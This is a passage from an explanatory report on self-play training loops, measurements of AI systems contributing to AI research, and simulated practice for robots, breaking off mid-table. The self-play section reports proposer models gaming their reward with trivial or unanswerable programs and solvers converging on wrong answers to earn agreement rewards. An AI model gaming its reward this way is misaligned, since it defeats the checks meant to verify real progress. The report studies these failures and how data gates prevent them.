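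C = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

If C is near zero, the new round contains little that the previous one did not. In the R-Zero run, C reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six methods the team tested, C similarly fell to about zero one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping at that point would have left their average accuracy at 46.3 per cent instead of 39.0, within a percentage point of what the best possible stopping time would have achieved.

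C works well as an alarm, but it measures novelty, not value. Random text would score highly, and so would a loop that alternated between geometry and algebra without improving at either. Liu and colleagues tried to measure useful structure more directly by adding up how much harder the data was for a model to predict at first than after training. In a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, this total fluctuated from round to round instead of growing. They caution that the measure is new and that few researchers have tested it.

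Repeated questions are one reason that new rounds contain so little to learn from. R-Zero penalises questions that share too many word sequences, but a proposer can avoid the penalty by rewording a problem and keeping the same maths, for example by replacing the baker's 84 rolls with a florist's 96 tulips. R-Diverse, a 2026 method, encourages more varied questions. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 46.2 per cent across ten benchmarks, against 43.2 per cent for R-Zero. The added variety delayed the eventual decline in accuracy but did not prevent it.

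Proposers can also exploit their reward. According to Liu and colleagues, Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged. A proposer rewarded for defeating the solver can do so most reliably by asking a question with no stable answer. For example, a program might print a set of words in an order that changes from run to run.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) examined two controls on this behaviour. A data gate decides which proposed tasks enter training, and reward grounding checks the solver's answers against the interpreter instead of against each other. Their gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They tested both controls on Python programs and on a small invented language in which every valid program has exactly one answer. The ranges in the table cover results under different rewards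 for the proposer.

| Data gate | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 14% | 53% |
| On | Interpreter's answer | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement among attempts | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Interpreter's answer | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement among attempts | under 1% | 18–38% |

Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as checking answers when the gate was in place, but no reward prevented collapse in Python when it was removed. In those runs, when agreement was rewarded, the solver's attempts all converged on the same wrong answers within about 200 steps and earned nearly the full reward. This happened faster when the proposer had access to the interpreter, apparently because it wrote tidier programs on which the solver's attempts could agree more easily.

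Chen and colleagues say in their survey that self-play collapses when either control fails. But Pu and colleagues found that the gate was enough by itself, at least for the one 4-billion-parameter model they tested. Without the gate, grounding still kept the solver near its starting level in the invented language. The gate is also an outside check, since it relies on running the program to test whether a question has a definite answer. The solver still has to find that answer.

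When the gate admitted 20 per cent of the invalid programs, it did little visible harm, and accuracy on Python was still 65 per cent. At 40 per cent, accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent. Average scores over a wider mix of tests didn't reveal this collapse because they stayed near their starting level. Even with a perfect gate, learning slowed after about 160 steps and eventually stopped, by which time fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs were entering the training pool.

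Training can be unstable even when the reward is reliable. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Lin in which models trained on code with a real pass-or-fail check improved and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes to near-zero performance.

### Longer runs and outside material

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the most sustained improvement among these systems. Its system kept improving through all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and a related method, G-Zero, peaked in the second round of the same comparison. J-Zero adds a judge that trains alongside the proposer and solver, so that the judge can keep distinguishing good answers from better ones as the solver improves.

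To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, the researchers used how two answers were produced to infer which was better. They ranked the solver's answer above the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. They also ranked an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an independent judge, agreed with the solver-over-proposer rankings 88 per cent of the time at first and about 66 per cent later. It agreed with only 21 per cent of the subtask rankings in the first round, but with 70 to 80 per cent in later rounds, when the solver had become good enough at subtasks for the method to help.

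The table shows average scores for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

| System | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training the judge clearly helped, but a fixed judge produced about 80 per cent of the gain on checkable tasks and 60 per cent on open-ended ones. That judge began as an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of preferences. R-Zero and G-Zero did not start from such a model, so the comparison partly measures the value of a good judge. Each round trained the solver for only 15 steps, and the resulting 150 steps over ten rounds are too few to show that Chu and colleagues have removed the plateau.

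Adding outside material is a more direct remedy for a loop that has run out of new information. In SPICE, a 2025 system, the proposer bases its questions on documents, so it can ask about things the solver doesn't know. Liu and colleagues point out that a fixed collection eventually runs out too, and argue that a loop should search for documents related to its current failures. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version of this by stopping their own loop at its warning point and adding outside examples that resembled the problems the model was getting wrong. The average maths score rose by another 2.1 points, from 53.6 to 55.7 per cent, compared with a gain of 1.1 points from favouring novel examples within the loop.

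### How accurate "zero data" is

Several of these systems claim to need no data. The claim refers to the training that follows pretraining, and even there its accuracy varies.

| System | Added to the pretrained model | Is "zero data" accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Instructions and format rules | Yes, after pretraining |
| Absolute Zero | A Python interpreter | Yes for human-written problems, but the interpreter supplies new information |
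| J-Zero | A reward model trained on preferences | No |
| SPICE | A collection of documents | No |

Unlike AlphaZero, all four start from models already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including maths problems, programs and worked solutions. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, self-play raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in Python, which the model had seen in pretraining, but by only 7 to 10 points in the invented language. The two tests also differ in difficulty and starting level, so pretraining may explain only part of the difference.

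A model can learn a lot from problems it sets itself and still do worse than one trained on material people chose. Qi and colleagues compared two released Absolute Zero models with the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters. All three scored between 72 and 75 per cent on a standard maths test. On the hardest competition problems, the instruction-tuned model scored 49.7 per cent and the better Absolute Zero model 40.1 per cent. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models started from different versions of Qwen and had different training.

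## When a self-improvement loop speeds up

A self-improvement loop speeds up only if each equal improvement takes less time than the one before. A model can help build its successor without making it better. R-Zero's loop, for example, kept running after the model's accuracy had begun to fall. Even when each model is better than the last, the pace of improvement may not increase. Engineers have long used computers to design faster chips, yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that steady progress in semiconductors, as in agriculture, has taken ever more research effort.

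METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found people using "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things: any feedback from a model's abilities to later models, feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and fully autonomous development. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term. They ask whether AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of computation stopped growing.

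### A model with one main number

Let S be software capability, meaning how much a developer can get from a fixed amount of computation, and let E be all the research effort spent so far. The standard model uses a number r, which is how many times S doubles when E doubles:

S = Eʳ

Doubling S therefore requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI systems do the research and their effort grows in step with S, that research also gets done twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

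time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much work at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long. With r = 2, it needs 1.41 times as much work and takes 0.71 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
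| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real system can double infinitely many times, so r must eventually fall, and the model applies only to the doublings before then.

The most demanding assumption is that research effort grows in proportion to capability. While people still do part of the work, doubling S might multiply research effort by only 2ˢ, with s below 1. The ratio then becomes 2^(1/r − s), and progress accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1.

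The model also holds r constant, although AI systems may improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose a training run divides its computation equally between two processes, and AI systems make one of them ten times as efficient. The run still needs 55 per cent of the original computation, and even cutting that process's computation to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts that fade unless AI systems also start improving the part that lags behind. They add that the loop needs only the abilities used in AI research, so it could speed up without comparable gains in other kinds of work.

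Finally, the model ignores the delay between finding an improvement and using it in a new system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay and defines a reproduction number, which compares the research productivity that an improvement adds with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, small gains grow, but each development cycle can multiply them by at most that number. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six-month cycles, a small lead grows by at most 50% every six months, however fast the research runs.

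Under this model, fast progress doesn't show that a loop is amplifying itself, because more chips or staff could have the same effect. A loop that has just begun to amplify itself may look like ordinary progress. Laboratories can also amplify each other's gains, for example through shared software or access to the same models. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 and each boosts the other's progress as strongly as its own, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.2.

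### What is known about r

When research effort and software capability both grow at steady rates, r is one growth rate divided by the other. Cunningham and colleagues assume algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so reaching a given level of ability takes a third as much computation as it did the year before. They assume research staff and experimental computation also triple each year, which gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary.

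That value is very uncertain. They cite estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole training process. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1. At the low end, each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last, and at the high end it would take 30 per cent less time.

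Some algorithmic advances also work only with more computation. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might be half as fast if training computation stayed constant, which would halve r. If r fell from 1.2 to 0.6, each doubling would take 59 per cent more time than the last, instead of 11 per cent less. Forethought expects progress to accelerate despite limits on data, but acknowledges that the dependence on computation could very plausibly prevent this acceleration.

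Cunningham and colleagues also expressed their condition as something a laboratory could look for, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this score. With r = 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points, a rise of about 15 per cent per point.

To estimate the actual rise, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 per cent per point over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. If r = 1 and staff and computation stopped growing, a rise of 9 per cent per point would make each doubling take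 about 35 per cent longer than the last.

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and their time is only one input to research. But the current effect could still be larger than 9 per cent, since Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising.

### What laboratories measure

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives several measures of how much Claude contributes to the company's work. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an estimate of how much AI research and development is done by AI. The last row of the table shows the results, as reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

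| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Lines merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1×, 2024 | 8×, second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April 2026 |
| Claude's next research step judged better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
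| Research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The first two rows measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that using Claude Mythos Preview raised output fourfold. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

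For the speed-up task, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training.

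The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model faster, shows how much the starting point matters. Contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions, The Decoder reported. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare research agents to robots that can pick only the lowest apples.

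The test of research judgement used 129 moments at which a researcher was about to take a detour. Claude proposed a next step without seeing what happened later, and another copy of Claude that could see the outcome chose the better step, Claude's or the researcher's. Picking moments when people went wrong favours the model. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

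The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Over 90 per cent of the work reached at least the level below that, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous. A score based on a cut-off can jump even when ability rises gradually. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of them across it.

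OpenAI used a different definition in *Research acceleration* (2026), where it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

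Outside tests of whole projects have been less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit Anthropic's view that choosing goals remains Claude's main weakness.

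### Whether progress is accelerating now

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making the other half four times as fast makes the project only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough. The disagreement is largely about how much research depends on computation, and there is little public evidence about that.

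Measuring the models directly avoids this conversion. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI. That is acceleration, but a single change of pace can't show that each gain is speeding up the next.

The strongest evidence for a more recent speed-up comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which gave METR deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, summarises the findings. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

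With public models alone, a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview could explain the data. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made a single jump less plausible. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis, the part most relevant to whether the acceleration continues, from the published report, so outsiders can't check it.

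METR's result is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and the earlier calculation of 9 per cent per point now seems out of date. The result doesn't establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because developers have been adding staff and chips, and self-sustaining acceleration would continue without more of either.

### Why the figures mix research with synthetic data

AI systems contribute to new models by doing research (writing code and running experiments) and by supplying training signals. The published figures combine these two contributions. For example, if Claude writes a program that generates ten thousand coding exercises, the program raises Claude's share of merged code, and training on the exercises may raise the next model's benchmark scores.

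Estimates of r have the same problem. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that extra computation doesn't explain. Forethought thinks a large part of that improvement may come from better data. A value of r based on past progress therefore partly reflects how quickly developers found or made good training data. Getting such data may become harder once models surpass the human experts who now help produce it.

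Each contribution can speed up progress without the other. The 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. At that time Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code, so AI research labour can't explain much of the change. Conversely, agents that make training programs run faster could speed up development even if people wrote every training document.

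Pretraining loss can help show whether a model's gains came during pretraining or afterwards, but not what caused them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company's pretraining losses fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4 on this measure almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's gains between those two models therefore came after pretraining. The later fall to below 0.8 could come from rephrased text, an algorithm that an agent discovered, or more computation. Changes in how the models divide text into tokens may also have affected the comparison.

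Separating the two contributions would take a controlled experiment. A developer could train four models with the same amount of computation, one for each combination of training methods developed with or without AI agents and data with or without synthetic material. Comparing the models would show how much AI agents and synthetic data each contribute and whether they work better together. None of the laboratory figures above comes from such a comparison. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

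## Simulated practice for robots

A robot practising with a real cup can make only one attempt at a time, and somebody has to put the cup back after each one. A physics simulator replaces the cup, the shelf and the robot's body with calculations, so the amount of practice depends on computing power.

### How a simulator produces experience

The simulator stores the position and speed of every object and robot joint, and uses them to draw what the robot's camera would see. The policy receives this image and returns a command, which the simulator converts into forces at the joints. It then works out which surfaces are touching, adds gravity, friction and contact forces, and moves everything forward by a small time step Δt:

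new speed = old speed + (force / mass) × Δt

new position = old position + new speed × Δt

The cycle repeats until the attempt ends, and the log can serve as a demonstration. The program stores the cup's exact position, so a line of code can also check whether the cup is on the shelf and supply a reward for reinforcement learning.

Shorter steps are more accurate but take more computation. A cup that falls freely for one second should drop 4.905 metres. With 2-millisecond steps, these two equations give 4.915 metres. With 20-millisecond steps, they need a tenth of the computation but give 5.003 metres.

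A simulator can run faster than real time because nothing has to physically move and a graphics processor can calculate thousands of copies at once. Four thousand copies running at normal speed would collect almost four weeks of practice in ten minutes. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used thousands of simulated robots to train a walking policy within minutes, and the policy was usable on a real robot.

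Simulated practice with cameras and cluttered rooms is much slower. For its MolmoBot project, described in *MolmoB0T* (2026), the research institute Ai2 used 100 graphics processors to generate about 88 hours of usable recordings per hour. Each processor produced slightly less than an hour of recordings per hour because setting up scenes took about half the time and the team discarded failed attempts. One processor still produced about 2.6 times as much as the team estimates one person can record by steering a real robot. At cloud prices, an hour of simulated recordings cost $2 to $5.

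### Where simulation and reality differ

The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this drop from its cause, the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments. A policy can perform well despite a large reality gap if it tolerates the differences, and even a small gap can make it fail, especially if it has learned to exploit an error in the simulator.

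| Source | Common simplification | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | A fixed value for each surface | Changes with speed, wear and dirt |
| Mass | A value somebody entered | Hard to measure, and changes when a cup is filled |
| Contact | Rigid, simplified shapes | Surfaces give way, stick and slip |
| Soft materials | Treated as rigid, or left out | Cloth, cables and packaging change shape |
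| Sensing | Clean images with simple random noise | Glare, lens distortion and missing depth readings |
| Delay | Motors respond instantly | Motors, electronics and communication all add lag |

Even a short camera delay matters. If an arm moves at 20 centimetres per second and its camera image is 100 milliseconds old, the hand is 2 centimetres from where the image shows it.

Developers can correct many errors in a simulated robot's shape, joint limits and camera positions by measuring the real machine. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) explains that errors in friction, contact, deformation and motor response are harder to remove, because current simulators capture these effects only partly. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), most simulators sacrifice some physical accuracy to keep the amount of computation manageable.

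### Randomising the settings

Instead of looking for one correct value for friction, a developer can train the policy on many values. This is called domain randomisation.

Suppose a gripper holds a cup between two fingers, each pressing with force F. Friction can support a weight of up to 2μF, where μ is the friction coefficient, so the cup stays up if

F ≥ mg / (2μ)

where m is the cup's mass and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. If every simulated cup weighs 300 grams and has a μ of 0.5, the gripper needs 2.9 newtons. A policy that learns to press with 3.5 newtons succeeds every time in simulation. But if the real cup is more slippery, with a μ of 0.3, it needs 4.9 newtons and the robot drops it.

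Suppose the developer varies the mass between 200 and 400 grams and μ between 0.2 and 0.8. The heaviest, most slippery cup needs 9.8 newtons, and the lightest, least slippery one needs 1.2. A policy that can't tell them apart has to press with almost 10 newtons every time, which could crush a paper cup, but one that can detect slipping can start gently and tighten its grip. Randomisation therefore works best when the robot can sense what it needs to adapt to. It also doesn't measure the real cup, so the policy may still fail if the developer chooses the wrong range.

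Ai2's team randomised lighting, textures, friction, inertia and joint damping. They also shifted the simulated wrist camera by up to 2 centimetres and tilted it by up to 8 degrees. During each demonstration, they added random errors to the arm's movements, typically about a tenth of the distance commanded. These errors put the arm slightly off course, so the recordings include recoveries, which ordinary demonstrations often lack.

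### Rewards, scenes and demonstrations

Language models can write the reward functions for simulated practice. A reward for lifting a cup might rise with the cup's height and fall with its distance from the gripper. If height counts for too much, the robot may learn to flick the cup into the air. *Eureka* (2023) had GPT-4 write reward programs, trained policies with them in simulation, and gave the results back to GPT-4 to improve the programs. The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one collection and on 15 of 20 dexterous-hand tasks in another. Some of the best had little in common with the human versions. A 2024 successor, *DrEureka*, also had a language model choose the ranges for randomisation. Both systems judged GPT-4's suggestions by their results in simulation, which can't reveal errors in the simulated physics.

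Generating scenes adds variety to a robot's practice. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* describes Ai2's collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes, 130,000 objects and 42 million ways to grasp them. Ordinary programs can arrange much of this material, while AI models supply details such as surface textures and descriptions of objects. Tasks can also come from combining simple skills. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) turns "put the mug in the sink" into a sequence in which the robot finds the mug, grasps it, drives to the sink and lets go.

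MimicGen, introduced in 2023, turns a few human demonstrations into many. A person first steers a simulated robot through the task, and the program divides the recording into segments, each tied to one object. If the mug in a new scene is 10 centimetres further left and turned by 30 degrees, the program shifts and turns the reaching movement to match. It then joins the adjusted segments and runs the result in the simulator. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to turn 100 human demonstrations of a kitchen task into 10,000. MimicGen's successors include DexMimicGen, for two-armed robots and humanoids, and MoMaGen, for robots that move around.

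The new recordings cover more positions but rarely contain a new technique. As Baik and Lee point out, demonstrations of pulling a cabinet open may not help a robot open one that requires a different motion. To avoid this limit, their system and MolmoBot replace the human demonstrator with a motion planner, a program that calculates collision-free paths. The planner can use the exact position of every object, which a real robot doesn't have. The policy learns to produce similar movements from camera images.

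### MolmoBot and training without real demonstrations

Ai2's planner tried different grasps, started again after a mistake, and gave up after more than three retries. Between 25 and 80 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the task, and the team kept only the successful ones. The resulting dataset has 1.7 million episodes, or 5,704 hours, from two types of robot. The team used this dataset, with no recordings from a real robot, to fine-tune a model already trained on images and text.

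The team then tested the policy on a real robot arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. The arm had to put everyday objects in or on containers, such as a banana in a bowl. The team mainly compared the policy with π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. To separate the effect of the data from that of the model, the team also trained a version called MolmoBot-Pi0 with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

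| Policy | Robot data | All four settings, 120 trials | Kitchen only, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| π0.5 | Real | 39.2% | 63.3% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| π0 | Real | 9.2% | 20.0% |

The kitchen camera was in a position common in the real data used to train π0.5. In that kitchen, MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 shrank to two successes out of 30 trials, which could easily be chance. Much of MolmoBot's overall advantage may therefore come from practising with cameras in many positions. That is still a real benefit of simulation, because moving a simulated camera takes almost no effort. But the result doesn't show that simulated demonstrations are generally better than real ones, and the real-robot comparison covered only picking up and placing objects.

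Opening doors was much harder. A policy trained only for doors succeeded in 77.7 per cent of simulated trials but in two of nine real ones. The researchers say hardware faults hampered the tests, and they recorded faults in five trials. However, the robot never grasped the handle in the other four. They attribute some of these failures to the training data, which contained few doors with handles on the right.

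The Decoder reports the view of Ranjay Krishna, a team director at Ai2, that the gap between simulation and reality shrinks when researchers greatly increase the variety of environments, objects and camera conditions. The MolmoBot experiments support this only in part. More demonstrations made the real robot better at picking up objects. More types of object helped in simulation, but the benefit on the real robot soon levelled off, and more environments made little difference in simulation or on the real robot. The real-robot tests used only 30 trials for each version, so they could have missed a modest effect.

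The door trials were MolmoBot's only real-world test on a mobile robot. In a later project that covered more tasks, Baik and Lee trained a two-armed wheeled robot on 35 simulated household tasks. On five real tasks, it completed an average of 54.4 per cent of the steps, a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 real demonstrations per task, all recorded in one mock kitchen. π0.5 completed 67.8 per cent of the steps in that kitchen, but only 21.3 per cent in a pantry and 29 per cent in a home, while the simulation-trained policy performed consistently in all three places.

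*Zero-HLM* (2026) compared equal amounts of simulated and real data for a humanoid robot. With 100 demonstrations per task, the policy trained in simulation succeeded in 43.3 per cent of real trials, close to the 46.7 per cent achieved with real demonstrations. Increasing the simulated set to 800 raised the success rate to 66.7 per cent.

Training in simulation can also make a policy better than the demonstrator it learned from. *FetchMan* (2026) first trained a humanoid to imitate a scripted controller, but its performance levelled off well below what was possible. The researchers attribute this to the controller's actions depending on its current phase in the script, which the policy couldn't observe. Reinforcement learning in simulation then improved the policy, and the gains carried over to the real robot.

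### Training on simulated and real data together

Developers who have some real demonstrations can combine them with simulated ones. Maddukuri and colleagues, a team that included NVIDIA researchers, mixed thousands of simulated demonstrations with a small number of real ones, 50 for each robot arm task and 20 for each humanoid task. The table compares policies trained only on the real data with policies trained on the full mixture.

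| Real task | Real data only | With simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: counter to sink | 44% | 72% | 36 |
| Arm: counter to cabinet | 38% | 72% | 32 |
| Arm: close a cabinet door | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Humanoid: move a cup | 65% | 85% | 20 |
| Humanoid: shelve a milk carton | 50% | 80% | 10 |
| Humanoid: pour | 65% | 90% | 10 |
| Average | 45.3% | 83.2% | |

The widely quoted "38%" is the difference between the two averages in percentage points, a relative increase of 84 per cent in the success rate. The figure comes from these six tasks, although NVIDIA's *R²D²*, a company summary, attributes it to a separate test with up to 400 real demonstrations.

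Much of the average gain comes from the cabinet door, and without it the gain is 27 points. The policy trained only on real data also reached 80 per cent on the door when the researchers doubled its demonstrations to 100, so part of the benefit came from replacing real data that would have been easy to collect. The researchers tested each policy at three points in training and reported the best result, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

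Simulated data helped even when it came from older datasets made for other tasks. For moving the cup, the best mixture drew 99 per cent of its training examples from simulation, but raising the share to 99.5 per cent or more lowered the success rate from 95 per cent to as little as 60. A small amount of real data was therefore essential. Using the simulator's default camera view, rather than matching it to the real camera, reduced success on the same task to 70 per cent. Tuning the simulated physics to the real robot made no difference, though moving a cup does not require very accurate physics.

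### Rebuilding real scenes

Real measurements can also improve the simulator. In system identification, a developer sends the same commands to the real and simulated robots and adjusts settings such as friction and delay until their movements match. If no settings make them match, a neural network can learn to correct the remaining error. In real-to-sim-to-real methods, a developer rebuilds a particular scene in simulation, trains a policy there, and runs that policy in the original place.

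*ZeroBot* (2026) trains a robot to move an object it has never handled to a chosen position. An image model generates a complete three-dimensional shape from a single view of the object, and the robot then learns the task within minutes of simulated practice. The hidden side of the shape is a guess based on other objects, and a picture doesn't directly measure weight or friction.

A rebuilt scene is also useful for testing policies. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran five policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects in a simulated copy and on a real SO-101 robot arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both, but every one scored higher in simulation. A developer could therefore use such a copy to choose between policies, but not to predict how often the chosen one will succeed. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds scenes automatically from real set-ups, and its simulated scores tracked real performance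 more closely than those of an earlier system, PolaRiS.

Important differences between models can still fail to show up in simulation. Ai2 trained one version of MolmoBot to output target joint positions and another to output changes in position. The two versions performed about equally well in simulation, but the first was much better on the real arm.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes the largest claims for rebuilt scenes. The company says its policies learn complex tasks with no real training data and then run reliably for hours. It also claims to be the first to show direct transfer across diverse robots and tasks. However, World Labs is promoting its own technology, and MolmoBot had transferred to two types of robot four months earlier, though its results with doors were weak. Other developers train a video model to generate the robot's experience instead of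 building a physics model.

### Why walking came before handling objects

Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in 2026, faster than the human record. The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Yet Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says picking up a Coke can is still very difficult. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, says dancing is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything."

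A walking robot mainly needs an accurate model of its own body, which its manufacturer can measure. Developers can cover many kinds of slippery or uneven ground by randomising a few simulator settings. A robot that handles objects keeps encountering new shapes, weights and materials, and its grip changes how the objects move. Physics is only part of the explanation, because dancing also requires only one routine, while useful work involves many tasks.

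If ease of simulation matters more than whether a robot uses its legs or hands, simulation should also help with handling tasks that have simple physics. Closing a cabinet door is a good test, because the door is rigid and can only turn on its hinge. Adding simulated data raised success on this task from 10 to 100 per cent. MolmoBot's results with rigid household objects also fit this explanation.

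Turning a sock inside out is the opposite case, because the fabric folds, stretches and slides over itself, so small errors in the simulated contact can change the result. Physical Intelligence taught a robot this task with 176 real demonstrations, about eight hours of data. Across the ten everyday tasks in that project, its robot succeeded 52 per cent of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. The company's choice of real data is consistent with this explanation, but nobody compared real and simulated data on the sock task, so it doesn't prove that simulation would have failed. Maddukuri and colleagues do say that soft objects and liquids remain difficult to simulate accurately, and their pouring task used a ping-pong ball instead of a liquid.

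## Generated video as robot training data

A physics simulator needs equations for every material in a scene, which makes cloth and liquids hard to simulate. A world model learns from recordings to predict what usually happens next, so nobody has to write equations for how water pours.

### How a world model differs from a simulator and a video generator

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, define an interactive world model as one that draws the next state from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the action:

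sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ)

In a video world model, the state s is one or a few camera images, and the action a is a robot movement.

| | What the user supplies | What determines the next image |
|---|---|---|
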